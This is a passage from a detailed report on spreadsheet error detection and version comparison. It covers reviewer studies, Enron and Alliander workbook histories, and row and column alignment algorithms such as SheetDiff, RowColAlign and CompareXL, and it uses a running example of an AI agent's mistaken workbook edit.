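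These participants were all seeing the spreadsheet for the first time. A professional who reviews a familiar model knows what each formula is for, which should make logic errors easier to recognise. But people may overlook their own mistakes for the same reason they made them. Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, had 72 students build a small model for pricing a wall, and 27 of the models contained errors. After 20 minutes of instruction on finding errors, 19 of those 27 students checked their models again, and only three (16%) corrected them.

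That rate cannot be compared directly with the 50% to 60% in Galletta's experiments, because the students had already had a chance to fix the obvious mistakes and 17 of the 30 errors in their models were omissions. Most often, they had forgotten that each crew had two workers. The owner of the example workbook, who knows the model but did not make the agent's mistakes, is in a better position than these students.

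Other features of the experiments probably made errors easier to find than they would be at work. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and Bishop and McDaid's workbook had 42 in three worksheets, whereas somebody checking a routine edit may expect none. Size can also make errors harder to find at work. Working spreadsheets can be as long and complicated as programs, and Panko cites detection rates of only 20% to 40% for single inspectors of software. Laboratory results may therefore not carry over to professional work, but that is no reason to assume that professionals find nearly every error.

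### Confidence

People who build spreadsheets tend to be much too confident in them. Brown and Gould found in 1987 that their nine experienced participants were very confident, although each had made at least one error without noticing. Panko and Featherman asked students in 1999 to estimate the probability that they had made an error in a spreadsheet they had just built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made one. When Panko later told the class this result and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

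Reviewers are overconfident too. Panko observed this among the students who inspected a spreadsheet alone and missed 37% of its errors. One explanation is that people remember the errors they catch but don't find out about the ones they miss, so catching a few makes them feel thorough.

In Hermans and colleagues' volume, Panko describes an experiment in which telling people about their mistakes reduced their confidence but reduced errors only minimally. In a similar experiment by Goo, feedback reduced confidence somewhat and had no significant effect on errors. Panko also describes a 1996 study in which Reithel, Nichols and Robinson showed people four spreadsheets, either small or large and either neatly or poorly formatted. People trusted the large, neat one far more than the other three, although large spreadsheets are more likely to contain an error than small ones.

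### Directing the reviewer's attention

Reviewers in these experiments searched a whole spreadsheet without an earlier version of the workbook or a list of changes. The results therefore do not show whether a change view helps people find more errors.

The closest comparison is a second experiment by Bishop and McDaid. They had noticed that people who inspected more cells also corrected more errors, so they built a tool with a button that highlighted every formula or number the user had not yet edited or selected for more than 0.3 seconds. Eight software development students used the tool and eight worked without it. Those with the tool inspected 90% of the cells, compared with 64% for the others, but both groups corrected 63% of the formula errors. Of all errors, the group with the tool corrected 62% and the group without it 59%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

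Inspecting many more cells had no visible effect on how many formula errors people found, though with only eight people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The earlier correlation may have arisen because careful people both look at more cells and examine them better. Highlighting can draw a reviewer to a cell, but the reviewer still has to work out what the formula should be.

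A tool called Exquisite gives more specific help. The user enters test inputs and the correct result, and the program works out which formulas could explain a wrong one. Jannach, Schmitz and Shchekotykhin report in Hermans and colleagues' volume that, in a study with 24 people, Exquisite users found errors more effectively and faster than those who had only Excel's own tools. But the user has to know the correct result first. In the example, the owner could use Exquisite to trace the faulty total only if they knew it should be 610.

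Researchers could test a change view directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same edited workbook and giving only one group a list of changes. In the example, the list would direct a reviewer to D4 but might omit the missed update in D7, and a reviewer who relied on it could be less likely to check the total than one who searched the whole worksheet. The experiment would need separate detection rates for source changes and missed updates because a single average could hide a gain in one and a loss in the other.

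## What changes between versions of real workbooks

Whether a list of changes helps a reviewer depends partly on its length and on whether it includes the faults. Archives of successive workbook versions provide evidence on both points, but they are rare because few people keep earlier versions in an orderly way and companies treat the files as confidential. Most of the evidence comes from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001.

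### Recovering versions from Enron's email

Enron's staff often updated a workbook and emailed the new version to colleagues. *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (Hermans and Murphy-Hill, 2015) presented a collection of workbooks from the email archive, but the collection did not show which files were versions of the same workbook. *VEnron* (Dou, Xu and colleagues, 2016) used the original emails to identify these versions.

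After removing duplicates and unreadable files, the researchers had 15,879 workbooks. They deleted numbers, names of months and words such as "final" from each filename, and grouped files whose shortened names matched. For example, May00_FOM_Req2.xls and Jun00_FOM_Req.xls went into the same group. They then checked the 307 groups with more than five workbooks by hand, looking at layouts, formulas and emails, and split or corrected them where necessary. This produced 360 groups containing 7,294 workbooks. Dates in the filenames and worksheets, and the times of the emails, helped them put each group in order.

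Dou and colleagues used Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare to compare each version with the next, and left out changes that Excel had made automatically. Each share in this table is the number of changes divided by the total number of cells, rows or columns in all the versions.

| What changed | Changes | Share | Groups affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered values | 8,347,649 | 20.3% of non-empty cells | 346 |
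| Formulas | 1,755,900 | 19.0% of formula cells | 217 |
| Rows | 332,957 | 11.7% of rows | 275 |
| Columns | 17,451 | 3.5% of columns | 204 |

The 20.3% is a share of all non-empty cells, including those with formulas. Among cells without formulas, the share is about 26%, so entered values changed more often than formulas. There were also far more entered values than formulas, so a plain list of changes would contain nearly five changed values for every changed formula. Spreadsheet Compare also reported 2.8 million changes in calculated results. If the list also included these, only about one entry in seven would be a changed formula.

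The 19% figure also overstates how many formulas people rewrote, because it counts every copy of a formula separately. Many of the versions are the same report for a new month, which explains why almost every group has changes in entered values.

### Errors that appear in later versions

Dou and colleagues found that 61 of the 360 groups (16.9%) had at least one version with more errors than the version before it. They counted only the error codes that Excel displays, such as #DIV/0! when a formula divides by zero and #REF! when a reference is invalid. They didn't try to count wrong formulas, because they didn't know what each formula was meant to do. Only 72 groups had any error codes, and the number of codes tended to rise in 42 of them and fall in 23.

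The figure therefore leaves out errors like the short total in the example workbook, which displays an ordinary number. It may also include harmless error codes, such as when a formula divides by a cell that nobody has filled in yet.

One of the Enron groups shows how a wrong formula can remain in a workbook without producing an error code. The workbook listed monthly and daily amounts of gas to put into storage. Many of its formulas divided a monthly amount by the number of days in the month, so somebody had to update the divisor every month. In the July version, E15 still contained =D15/30 instead of =D15/31. The result was correct anyway because D15 was 0.

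The same workbook had other hidden faults. In the June version, somebody had replaced two formulas with 0, the value they would have calculated. In August, somebody entered =96068/31 in E11, typing the monthly amount instead of referring to D11. Excel marked this cell as inconsistent with its neighbours, but nobody changed it. The wrong divisor in E15 was still in the last version of the group.

### Grouping workbooks by content

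That group was missing part of the workbook's history. In September its users changed their filenames, and the new file, FOM 0900.xls, ended up in a different group. *SpreadCluster* (Xu, Dou and colleagues, 2017) shows that by then somebody had rearranged the worksheet to calculate monthly amounts from daily ones, and the faulty formula had disappeared.

SpreadCluster, the program they developed, avoids this problem by comparing table headers and worksheet names instead of filenames. It leaves out formulas, because inserting a single row can alter them. The program works in three steps:

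1. It scores the similarity of the headers in each pair of worksheets from 0 to 1, giving less weight to headers that are common throughout the collection. Two worksheets match if they score at least 0.60 and their names share a keyword, such as "Storage".
2. It divides the number of worksheets that have a match by the total number in both workbooks. If two workbooks have four worksheets each and two pairs match, the result is (2 + 2) / (4 + 4), or 0.5.
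3. It adds a workbook to a group if this result is at least 0.33 for any workbook already in the group. A workbook can therefore stay in its group while it changes gradually, even if the first and last versions have little in common.

Xu and colleagues counted a group as correct only if it contained exactly the right files. SpreadCluster got 78.5% of its groups right, compared with 59.8% for grouping by filename. It also recovered 70.7% of the known groups, compared with 48.7% for filename grouping. Both recovery rates are probably too high, because the researchers knew only about groups that one of the two methods had helped them find.

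The resulting larger collection, VEnron2, has 1,609 groups and 12,254 workbooks. The change rates in the table come from the original VEnron because Xu and colleagues did not analyse changes within the new groups.

### Errors in copied worksheets

People often start a new report by copying a worksheet and filling in new data. To study what goes wrong, Xu, Dou and colleagues searched the Enron workbooks for worksheets marked "template" or "blank" (*How Are Spreadsheet Templates Used in Practice*, 2018). They found 47 templates and, in the same workbooks, 490 worksheets apparently made from them. They aligned each copy with its template by hand and compared the cells.

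Users had introduced at least one error when working with 37 of the 47 templates (79%).

| Error in the copy | Errors | Copies affected | Templates affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing formula | 18,741 | 317 | 34 |
| Range error | 605 | 63 | 16 |
| Formula inconsistent with the template | 451 | 50 | 11 |
| Unnecessary formula | 168 | 64 | 12 |

In 17,552 cases, or 88% of all the errors, a user had overwritten a formula with a constant. The AI agent in the example made the same mistake in D4. Each cell counts as one error, and copies with missing formulas lacked 59 on average, so pasting one block of numbers could account for dozens of errors. Xu and colleagues could not ask the users what they intended either, and some of the replacements may have been deliberate, as when a user enters a known figure over a forecast.

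Most range errors arose when users added cells at the edge of a range, as in D7. Inconsistent formulas most often arose when users accepted an incorrect repair that Excel suggested, which happened in 217 cases.

Some errors were already in the templates. One total was =SUM(AA46:AA50) when it should have included AA51, and a copy of the template had the same short range.

Prepared templates were uncommon, however. In a random sample of 100 workbooks with at least three non-empty worksheets, 48 contained similar worksheets but only three had a template. In the others, users had probably reused an earlier worksheet, such as the previous month's. Xu and colleagues examined 168 pairs of this kind and found errors in 54 of the newer worksheets (32%). These worksheets lacked 365 formulas, of which 229 were already missing from the older worksheet and 101 were deleted when users cleared the old data.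 The 32% is not comparable with the 79% for templates, because a template counted as affected if any of its copies, about ten on average, had an error.

### Three years of versions at Alliander

Jansen and colleagues wanted to know why people change formulas, so they needed workbooks whose makers they could interview. Alliander, a Dutch electricity and gas network operator, gave them 73 versions of two workbooks, each covering about three years. The makers put the versions in order. The researchers used FormulaMatch, a program they had written, to match the unique formulas in successive versions, and calculated the share that changed each time. They then discussed the results with the makers.

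The first workbook was a monthly report on failures in the gas network. Over 35 versions it grew from 383 to 36,079 non-empty cells and from 8 to 87 unique formulas. Its formulas hardly changed at first, apart from adjustments at the start of a new year. In version 14, the maker added a set of formulas that needed adjusting for each new month of data. From version 15 on, about 40% of the unique formulas changed each month.

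Version 19 was an exception. The maker added the new month's data as usual but forgot to adjust the formulas, so the share of changed formulas fell from 32% to zero. A list of formula changes for that month would have been empty, which might have reassured a reviewer who didn't know the workbook's history.

FormulaMatch found 617 changes in the first workbook, but they affected only 62 unique formulas. About half of these formulas changed one to four times, and the other half changed 13 to 20 times. Complicated formulas did not change especially often. The workbook's maker considered the forecast its most complex part, but only three of the changes were there.

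The second workbook, which analysed failures in the medium-voltage electricity grid, was more stable. Jansen and colleagues found 76 changes to 18 unique formulas across 38 versions. Two formulas needed a new range every month, and two others changed once a year because the last month of the year required a different calculation. Four more had the year typed into them and had to change in January 2017. The workbook had about 1,000 formula cells for each unique formula, so a list of changed cells could have been hundreds of times longer than a list of changed unique formulas.

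Both makers said most changes came from readers asking for more information. They also changed formulas to make the workbooks easier to maintain. Neither mentioned correcting errors, but the researchers found corrections in the files. Both makers knew that some formulas needed regular adjustment but said they lacked the time to redesign them.

The discussions produced several ideas for helping people maintain workbooks. A program could summarise changes by unique formula, warn about sudden rises or drops in the rate of change, and list the formulas that had changed often so that the workbook's maker could check them.

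The checklist would probably catch more than the warning. Version 19 stood out because its maker had forgotten all 25 formulas. Forgetting only one would have lowered the rate by little more than one percentage point, and nobody would have noticed. Somebody made this kind of error in Enron's storage workbook, updating most of the divisors for July but missing E15. A checklist based on earlier versions could have included that cell. Neither method works for a new workbook. Jansen and colleagues did not test whether their ideas help people find errors, and their evidence comes from only two workbooks in one department.

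### A collection of real errors

Researchers who test error-finding programs often plant errors in correct workbooks because they have few real errors to work with. Schmitz and Jannach, in *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, found real errors by looking for corrections. They searched email conversations for words such as "error" and compared workbooks with identical filenames that differed in at most three formulas, counting copies of the same formula once. At least two experts had to agree that a change concerned an error.

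The sender of one email attached a revised workbook and wrote that a colleague had pointed out an error. Comparing the versions showed that D6 had changed from =D4*1500 to =D10*1500. In the new version of another workbook, six copied formulas were also multiplied by the gas price, with the comment "Had to scale column M by the gas price!!!"

*The Enron Errors Corpus* (Schmitz and Jannach, 2016) lists 36 errors, 28 of them quantitative and eight qualitative. Users corrected 29 in a later version, five remained unchanged, and the other two first appeared in later versions. Those two were a range error and a "fixed value" in a formula cell, much like the agent's two faults. TU Graz's *Enron Error Corpus* adds files that identify the faulty cells, so that researchers can test programs automatically.

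Range errors make up 15 of the 36 entries (42%) but only 3% of the errors in the template study. The figures differ partly because Schmitz and Jannach count copied formulas once, while Xu and colleagues count every cell. People may also be more likely to correct a total that looks wrong than a typed number that happens to be right. The collection is useful for testing programs, but not for estimating how common each type of error is.

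### Intent, unnoticed errors and AI edits

Two versions of a file show what changed but seldom why. Dou and colleagues ran a keyword search on the emails carrying the VEnron workbooks and found that 77% did not mention spreadsheets, errors or changes. The formulas alone may not explain a change either. Xu (2017), in *Understanding Spreadsheet Evolution in Practice*, gives the example of SUM(A1:A10) becoming SUM(A1:A11), which is correct if somebody has inserted a row within the range.

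Developers of benchmarks for AI agents face the same difficulty when they turn old workbooks into tasks. *FINCH* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to infer the purpose of the changes between versions. Experts then decided whether the changes formed a meaningful task, rewrote the description and removed unrelated changes from the files. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single finished workbook, removes its formulas, charts and other calculated parts, and works out the orders in which somebody could have added them. A chart must come after the column it displays, for example, but many orders usually remain possible and the file does not record the real one.

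Email archives also miss any version that nobody sent. If a user broke a formula and repaired it before emailing the workbook, the archive has no record of the error. Comparing versions also cannot reveal an error that is present in all of them.

None of these archives contains edits by AI agents. The Enron workbooks are more than 20 years old, and the Alliander versions end in February 2017. Agents may make different mistakes than people do, and they can make many changes before anyone looks at the file. If the agent in the example saved the workbook only when it finished, an archive would contain one version from before the task and one from after, and a comparison of the two would show the requested and unrequested changes mixed together.

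## Matching rows and columns between two versions

Before a program can list the changes between two saved versions, it has to match the cells in one with the cells in the other. The simplest method is to match cells that have the same address, such as A1 with A1. In the example workbook, this method pairs the wrong cells from row 6 down because the agent inserted the fifth product there.

| Row | Old version | New version | Cells that differ |
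|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 | Products 1, 2 and 4 | Products 1, 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Product 3 | Product 3, with 150 typed in D4 | 1 |
| 6 | Total | Product 5 | 4 |
| 7 | Tax rate | Total | 2 |
| 8 | Tax | Tax rate | 2 |
| 9 | Empty | Tax | 2 |

The result is a list of 11 changed cells, in which the most important one, D4, is easy to overlook. A correct alignment pairs old rows 6, 7 and 8 with new rows 7, 8 and 9, respectively, and reports one new row and one edited cell. The difference grows with the size of the worksheet, and Meerkerk notes that a single inserted row can show up as 10,000 changed cells.

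### The longest common subsequence

Inserted lines cause the same problem in text files. Most text comparison programs, like diff, look for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. They do this because a program that simply skipped ahead from the first mismatch until the lines matched again couldn't determine how far to skip in each version if somebody had deleted some lines and added others in the same place.

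Suppose the old version has the lines P, Q, R and T, and the new one has P, R, S and T. The longest common subsequence is P, R, T, so Q was deleted and S was added. To find it, a program can fill in a table in which L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. L is zero if i or j is zero, and the other entries follow from two rules:

- If old line i equals new line j, then L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
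- Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

| Old \ New | P | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| T | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right entry gives the length, which is three. Tracing back through the choices that produced it gives the lines themselves. This method of building a solution from the stored solutions of smaller problems is called dynamic programming.

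The longest common subsequence also gives the shortest list of deletions and additions that turns one version into the other. Here that list has 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2 entries. Myers (1986) used this connection in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* to develop a method that is fast when the versions differ little, as they usually do after an edit.

Two sequences can have more than one longest common subsequence. In Meerkerk's example, the strings abcdbb and cbacbaaba have both acbb and bcbb in common. In a worksheet, this happens when someone adds a blank row next to another blank row, because nothing in the cells shows which of the two is new.

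For two versions with n lines each, the table has n² entries. Theorists had shown that no method could be substantially faster on every input unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, was false. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a weaker conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. This also refutes the strong version, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The argument against a faster method therefore no longer holds, but the refutation does not provide one.

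Treating each worksheet row as a line of text would handle the agent's new row but not the edit in D4. Because the old and new versions of row 4 differ, the program would report one row deleted and another added. *The objective of tablediff* describes a function that avoids this by scoring each pair of rows between 0 and 1 and looking for the common subsequence with the highest total score. The two versions of row 4 share three of their four cells, which is enough to pair them. The function sometimes skips a row's best match because another choice improves the alignment of the whole table.

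### From one dimension to two

Matching rows is not enough if somebody has also inserted a column. Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2022), in *GriTS*, describe the two-dimensional version of the problem. Call the two worksheets A and B. The program chooses some rows and columns of A, and equally many of B, keeping them in order. This gives two smaller grids, A′ and B′, of the same size. The aim is to choose them so that as many cells as possible match, which means maximising

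Σ f(A′ᵢⱼ, B′ᵢⱼ)

where f is 1 if the two cells are equal and 0 if they are not.

This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the grids grow. The best choice of rows depends on the choice of columns, and vice versa. Smock and colleagues therefore align the rows and the columns separately. They used this method to score programs that extract tables from documents. On a large collection of such tables, the score their method reached was almost the same as the upper limit they calculated for the best possible score, so separating rows from columns seems to lose little accuracy, at least for tables of that kind.

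A simpler way to match rows and columns can be to compare their labels. *SpLyCI*, a method for combining spreadsheets, assumes that two rows or columns match if their first cells match. In the example, the labels in column A would align every row correctly. The rule is less useful when labels are missing, repeated or edited.

### SheetDiff

Chambers, Erwig and Luckey (2010), in *SheetDiff*, wanted to show people the changes between two spreadsheets in a concise form. Their program transforms the old worksheet into the new one step by step:

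1. It compares the two worksheets by address and finds the row and the column with the most differing cells.
2. It tries four edits to the old worksheet: deleting that row, deleting that column, inserting the new version's row at that position, and inserting the new version's column there.
3. It keeps the edit that leaves the fewest differing cells and adds it to the list of changes.
4. It repeats these steps until the worksheets are similar enough, and then lists the remaining differences as edits to single cells.

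In the example, row 6 and column D have the most differing cells. Inserting the new row 6 reduces the differences from 11 to two, far fewer than the other three edits would leave. The remaining differences are D4 and, if the program compares formulas as plain text, the tax formula that Excel adjusted.

This kind of algorithm is greedy, because it takes whatever looks best at each step without considering later steps. That works for the example but not always. Suppose a worksheet has three rows and four columns, all with different values, and somebody retypes the whole middle row, so that four cells differ. Deleting or inserting a row misaligns the last row and leaves eight differences, and deleting or inserting a column leaves at least six. If the program has not yet reached its similarity threshold, it has to make one of these edits anyway. It might delete the last column and then need another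 step to put a column back.

An edit by SheetDiff can make the worksheets less similar, so the program is not guaranteed to get closer to the new version over time. Meerkerk explains that SheetDiff sometimes inserts a row and later deletes it, and that in some cases it never stops.

### RowColAlign

Harutyunyan and colleagues developed a different algorithm, RowColAlign, which examines all the rows together before identifying any edits. As Meerkerk describes it, the algorithm first finds the rows that the two versions have in common, then the columns. It sets aside the deleted and inserted rows and columns and compares the remaining cells in pairs. If two matched rows or columns are mostly different, it reports a row or column edit instead of many cell edits.

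To align the rows, the algorithm uses one dynamic programming calculation inside another. The inner one takes an old row i and a new row j and finds the length of the longest common subsequence of their cells, s(i, j). Since a subsequence can skip cells, two rows still score well if somebody has inserted a column. The outer calculation then finds the best total score for the first i old rows and the first j new rows:

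S(i, j) = max{ S(i − 1, j), S(i, j − 1), S(i − 1, j − 1) + s(i, j) }

The first two options leave a row without a partner, and the third pairs the two rows. In the example, the old and new rows for product 3 match in three cells, as do the two tax rows if the program compares formulas as text and counts blank cells. The other five old rows match their partners in all four cells. The best total is therefore 5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 26, and the new product's row has no partner.

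Comparing every pair of rows is slow. If each worksheet has n rows and n columns, there are n² pairs, and comparing each pair takes about n² steps, so the total grows as n⁴. Doubling the number of rows and columns makes the comparison take 16 times as long. It also needs a lot of memory, because two worksheets with 10,000 rows each require a table with 100 million entries.

Memory use is easier to reduce than running time. Gusfield points out that each row of such a table depends only on the row before it, so a program that needs only the final score can store two rows and discard the rest. The program would still have to compare 100 million pairs of worksheet rows.

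### The planted-model test

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both algorithms on spreadsheets they had altered at random. Because they had made the changes, they knew the correct answer in each case. They varied the height and width of the spreadsheets, the number of different values a cell could contain, and the probabilities of deleting a row or column and of editing a cell.

SheetDiff made errors even on moderately difficult cases, and its error rates varied unpredictably. On the hardest cases, large spreadsheets with many changes, its error rates were 52%, 60% and 96%, depending on the number of possible cell values. RowColAlign found the correct alignment and cell edits every time.

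The test is strong evidence that the greedy method is unreliable, but weaker evidence that RowColAlign would make no errors on working files, because the planted changes were all of kinds it is designed to find. The spreadsheets contained no formulas, so one inserted row could not alter hundreds of other cells. RowColAlign also does not recognise copying and pasting, moving a block of cells, or filling a formula down part of a column, none of which has to affect a whole row or column.

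### CompareXL

Meerkerk built a program called CompareXL to make this approach practical for real workbooks. It analyses the structure of both versions, detects changes, and then combines related changes into a shorter list.

CompareXL begins its structure analysis by pairing worksheets that have the same name. It then tries to pair the rest by an internal identifier that stays the same when a user renames a worksheet, and reports any still unpaired as deleted or inserted. Comparing their contents might pair some of these. *Oh That Looks Familiar* (2025) measures the similarity of spreadsheets from the meaning, data type and position of their cells, although its purpose is to find files built on the same template.

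#### Hashing

To avoid running the slow alignment on whole worksheets, CompareXL first looks for rows and columns that have not changed. It converts the formula or value in each cell into a 32-bit number, called a hash, which is always the same for equal contents. It then multiplies each hash by the cell's column position and adds the results to get one number for the row. Without the multiplication, a row with 42 in column A would have the same number as a row with 42 in column B. It calculates a number for each column in the same way, using row positions as multipliers.

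If only ten of 10,000 rows have changed, comparing these numbers leaves a thousandth of the cells to inspect closely. However, two different cells can have the same hash. If only one cell in a row was edited, as in row 4 of the example, one such coincidence is enough for CompareXL to overlook the change, because the other cells are identical. Meerkerk argues that it would have to happen in every cell of a row or column, but that is true only if every cell was edited. Such coincidences will be rare, because there are more than four billion possible hashes.

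#### Alignment

CompareXL finds the longest common subsequence of the row numbers, and does the same for the columns. Rows in the common subsequence are unchanged. CompareXL groups the other rows into segments by which unchanged rows they fall between. If a segment has rows in only one version, they were deleted or inserted. If it has rows in both, CompareXL aligns the segment with a modified version of RowColAlign. When the columns are more alike than the rows, it uses segments of columns instead.

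In the example, with formulas in R1C1 notation, the changed rows form two segments. One contains row 4 from each version. The other contains the old total row, the new product's row and the new total row, because the total's R1C1 text changed when it moved. CompareXL has to compare three pairs of rows in detail, whereas RowColAlign would compare all 56 pairs of the seven old rows and eight new ones.

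Meerkerk also changed how the algorithm scores similarity. Empty cells count half as much as filled ones, because mostly blank rows would otherwise match each other too easily. To be matched, two rows must score at least 5% of the row's width, so that a new row with a single entry isn't paired with an unrelated one.

Hashing doesn't help when somebody inserts both a row and a column. The new column changes every row's hash value, and the new row changes the hash value of every column with contents below the insertion. CompareXL may then have to run the slow alignment on the whole worksheet.

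#### Detecting and combining changes

After aligning the rows and columns, CompareXL compares each old cell with its match in the new version. It classifies each change by whether the two cells are empty, hold a value or hold a formula. For D4, it reports that a formula became a value, which is what the agent did. CompareXL adjusts old formulas for inserted and deleted rows and columns before comparing them, so the tax formula doesn't appear as a change. It also ignores changes in calculated results.

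If every cell in a row is different, the user may have retyped the row or deleted it and inserted another. Both actions produce the same file, so a comparison can't tell them apart, and CompareXL reports edited cells. If a table ends in row 10 and somebody types a value in row 1000, the used part of the worksheet grows by 990 rows, but CompareXL reports only the new value and no inserted rows.

The last step combines neighbouring changes. If a user imports 100,000 rows with ten columns into a new worksheet, CompareXL shows the million new values as one inserted worksheet that the user can expand. For the example workbook, the list would have two entries: row 6 inserted with its contents, and D4 changed. The short total in D7 would not appear, because its formula is the same in both versions.

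#### Tests

Meerkerk tested CompareXL on 31 labelled corrections from the errors that Schmitz and Jannach had collected from Enron. CompareXL correctly identified 29 of them (94%), including all 12 corrected ranges. It reported one changed formula as a changed value and missed a change in a reference to another file. The test did not count changes that CompareXL reported by mistake. It was also an easy test of alignment, because Schmitz and Jannach had found many of the errors by looking for versions that differed in only a few formulas.

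A second test used the first two versions from each of 1,973 groups of workbooks, most of them from VEnron2. CompareXL completed 1,868 of these comparisons (95%), while 97 ended in an error and eight took longer than five minutes. Meerkerk attributes the errors mainly to trouble reading unusual files. Of the completed comparisons, 69% took no more than a tenth of a second and 6% took more than one second. The test did not check whether the results were correct.

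The third test used 16 large workbooks of 1 to 82 megabytes, and CompareXL finished 13 of them within the one-hour limit. The other three took less than a minute when Meerkerk compared each file with itself, so size alone did not cause the timeouts. Meerkerk attributes them to the large number of differences, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one pair with 2.9 million changes took 52 seconds while another with only 168 took almost ten minutes. The arrangement of the changes probably matters more, since mixed row and column changes are harder to align than whole inserted rows.

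### Moved blocks and shifted cells

People who tried CompareXL found that it can also give wrong results when both rows and columns have changed. Another weakness appeared when they inserted a single cell and let Excel shift its neighbours. If the agent in the example had inserted only a cell at D6, the formulas below it would have moved down while their labels in column A stayed where they were. No pairing of whole rows can describe that edit, so CompareXL reports the shifted cells as changes.

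Moved blocks cause a similar difficulty. When Meerkerk cut a block of five rows and two columns and pasted it elsewhere, none of the ten existing tools in a survey detected the move. Those that compared cells properly reported ten deletions and ten insertions, and CompareXL would do the same. This happens because a common subsequence has to keep its items in order. If somebody moves product 1 below product 4, the longest common subsequence is products 2, 3 and 4, so product 1 appears as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another.

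A reviewer can probably recognise a small move from such a list. When a large block moves, it is hard to tell whether every formula arrived unchanged. If an agent moves a hundred formulas and alters one of them, that edit appears among 200 entries.

To detect moves in the Enron workbooks, Schmitz and Jannach's program checks whether the formula from a changed cell appears elsewhere in the new version with identical surroundings. If it does, the program treats the whole area as moved. Meerkerk suggests that CompareXL could similarly match the contents of deleted cells with those of inserted cells after its normal comparison. Either method could identify the wrong destination if a worksheet contains several identical blocks, and requiring an exact match would miss a block that somebody both moved and edited.

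## Comparing formulas, ranges and recalculated values

Once a program has aligned the rows and columns of two versions, it can compare the formulas in matching cells. After the agent's edit to the example workbook, the difference in the tax formula shows up only in A1 notation, and the difference in the total formula only in R1C1 notation. The change to the tax formula is harmless, but the change to the total formula points to the missed update, because its range no longer reaches the row directly above the total.

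### Why neither notation is enough

A changed R1C1 text can mean a missed update, but the text also changes when a range expands correctly. This table shows the total after somebody inserts a new product in three different places.

| Position of the new row | Total in A1 notation | Total in R1C1 notation | Includes the new row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new row | =SUM(D2:D5) | =SUM(R[-4]C:R[-1]C) | |
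| Above product 1 | =SUM(D3:D6) | =SUM(R[-4]C:R[-1]C) | No |
| Between products 3 and 4 | =SUM(D2:D6) | =SUM(R[-5]C:R[-1]C) | Yes |
| Below product 4 | =SUM(D2:D5) | =SUM(R[-5]C:R[-2]C) | No |

If a row is inserted just above or just below a summed range, the total leaves it out and is wrong. The formula's R1C1 text stays the same in the first case, and its A1 text stays the same in the second. Both texts change when the row is inserted inside the range, which is the only case where the total is correct. *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets* (2009) describes the two faulty cases and recommends that every summed range begin and end at a blank cell, so that new rows fall inside it.

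Users find these rules hard to predict. In *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) asked five graduate students how each kind of insertion affects a total. Four knew that the total leaves out a row inserted just below its range, and three knew that it includes a row inserted in the middle. None correctly predicted the effect of inserting a row just above the range.

### Adjusting the references first

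To avoid false reports, a program can adjust the old references before it compares formulas, as CompareXL does:

1. It uses the alignment to list where each old row went. In the example, rows 2 to 5 stay where they are, and rows 6, 7 and 8 become rows 7, 8 and 9.
2. It rewrites the references in every old formula according to this list. =D6*D7 becomes =D7*D8, and =SUM(D2:D5) stays the same.
3. It compares each rewritten formula with the one in the matching new cell. Any remaining difference is a source change.

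Both formulas now match. The harmless change in the tax disappears from the list, but so does the missed update in the total.

To find this omission, the program needs a separate check for ranges that stop next to an inserted row. If the new cell contains the same unique formula as the cells in the range, the range should probably include it. In the example, D6 is directly below D2:D5 and contains =RC[-2]*RC[-1], as do D2, D3 and D5, so the program would warn about the total. It would not warn if the new row were between products 3 and 4.

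Such a warning could be useful because many people overlook these errors. In Coblenz and colleagues' main study, 12 people worked in Google Sheets. In one task, they calculated totals and averages for a table of training classes, then added three classes, two of which belonged at the ends of the table. One participant avoided the problem by referring to whole columns, four corrected their ranges, four corrected only one end of their ranges, and three changed nothing. In another task, ten of the 12 added a project to a gradebook but left it out of the project average.

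Coblenz and colleagues also built a spreadsheet program, Kale, in which a formula can refer to one cell, a whole row or a whole column, but not to part of a row or column. All 13 people who used Kale got the ranges right in the training task, but 11 of them left the new project out of the average, because that formula covered only part of each row and had to list its cells one by one.

### Data that moves under a formula

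Sorting can break a formula without changing its text in either notation. Participants in the same study calculated the average test score of Class A and later sorted all students by last name. A formula that referred to Class A's rows by position then averaged the scores of whichever students were now in those rows. Of the nine Google Sheets users who reached this point without another mistake, four corrected the formula and five left it wrong.

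Named cells caused similar trouble. Google Sheets and Excel let users name a cell and use the name in formulas. The name moves with the cell's contents when users cut and paste them, but stays in place when users sort the rows. Seven participants ended up with formulas that used the wrong students' scores, and none of them corrected the error.

A comparison can detect this only if it identifies which rows have moved and then checks whether each formula still uses the same records. An alignment that keeps rows in their original order can't identify moved rows, so the formula appears unchanged.

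### Rectangles and risk levels

Even a correct list of changes can be long. DiffXL, a method that Hunt (2009), in *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets*, proposed for business use, shortens it by describing each worksheet as a set of rectangles. All cells in a rectangle either have the same R1C1 formula or have no formula. DiffXL stores the position, size and formula of each rectangle and compares the stored lists. For column D of the example, they look like this:

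| Before: cells | Before: contents | After: cells | After: contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2:D5 | =RC[-2]*RC[-1] | D2:D3 | =RC[-2]*RC[-1] |
| | | D4 | Value |
| | | D5:D6 | =RC[-2]*RC[-1] |
| D6 | =SUM(R[-4]C:R[-1]C) | D7 | =SUM(R[-5]C:R[-2]C) |
| D7 | Value | D8 | Value |
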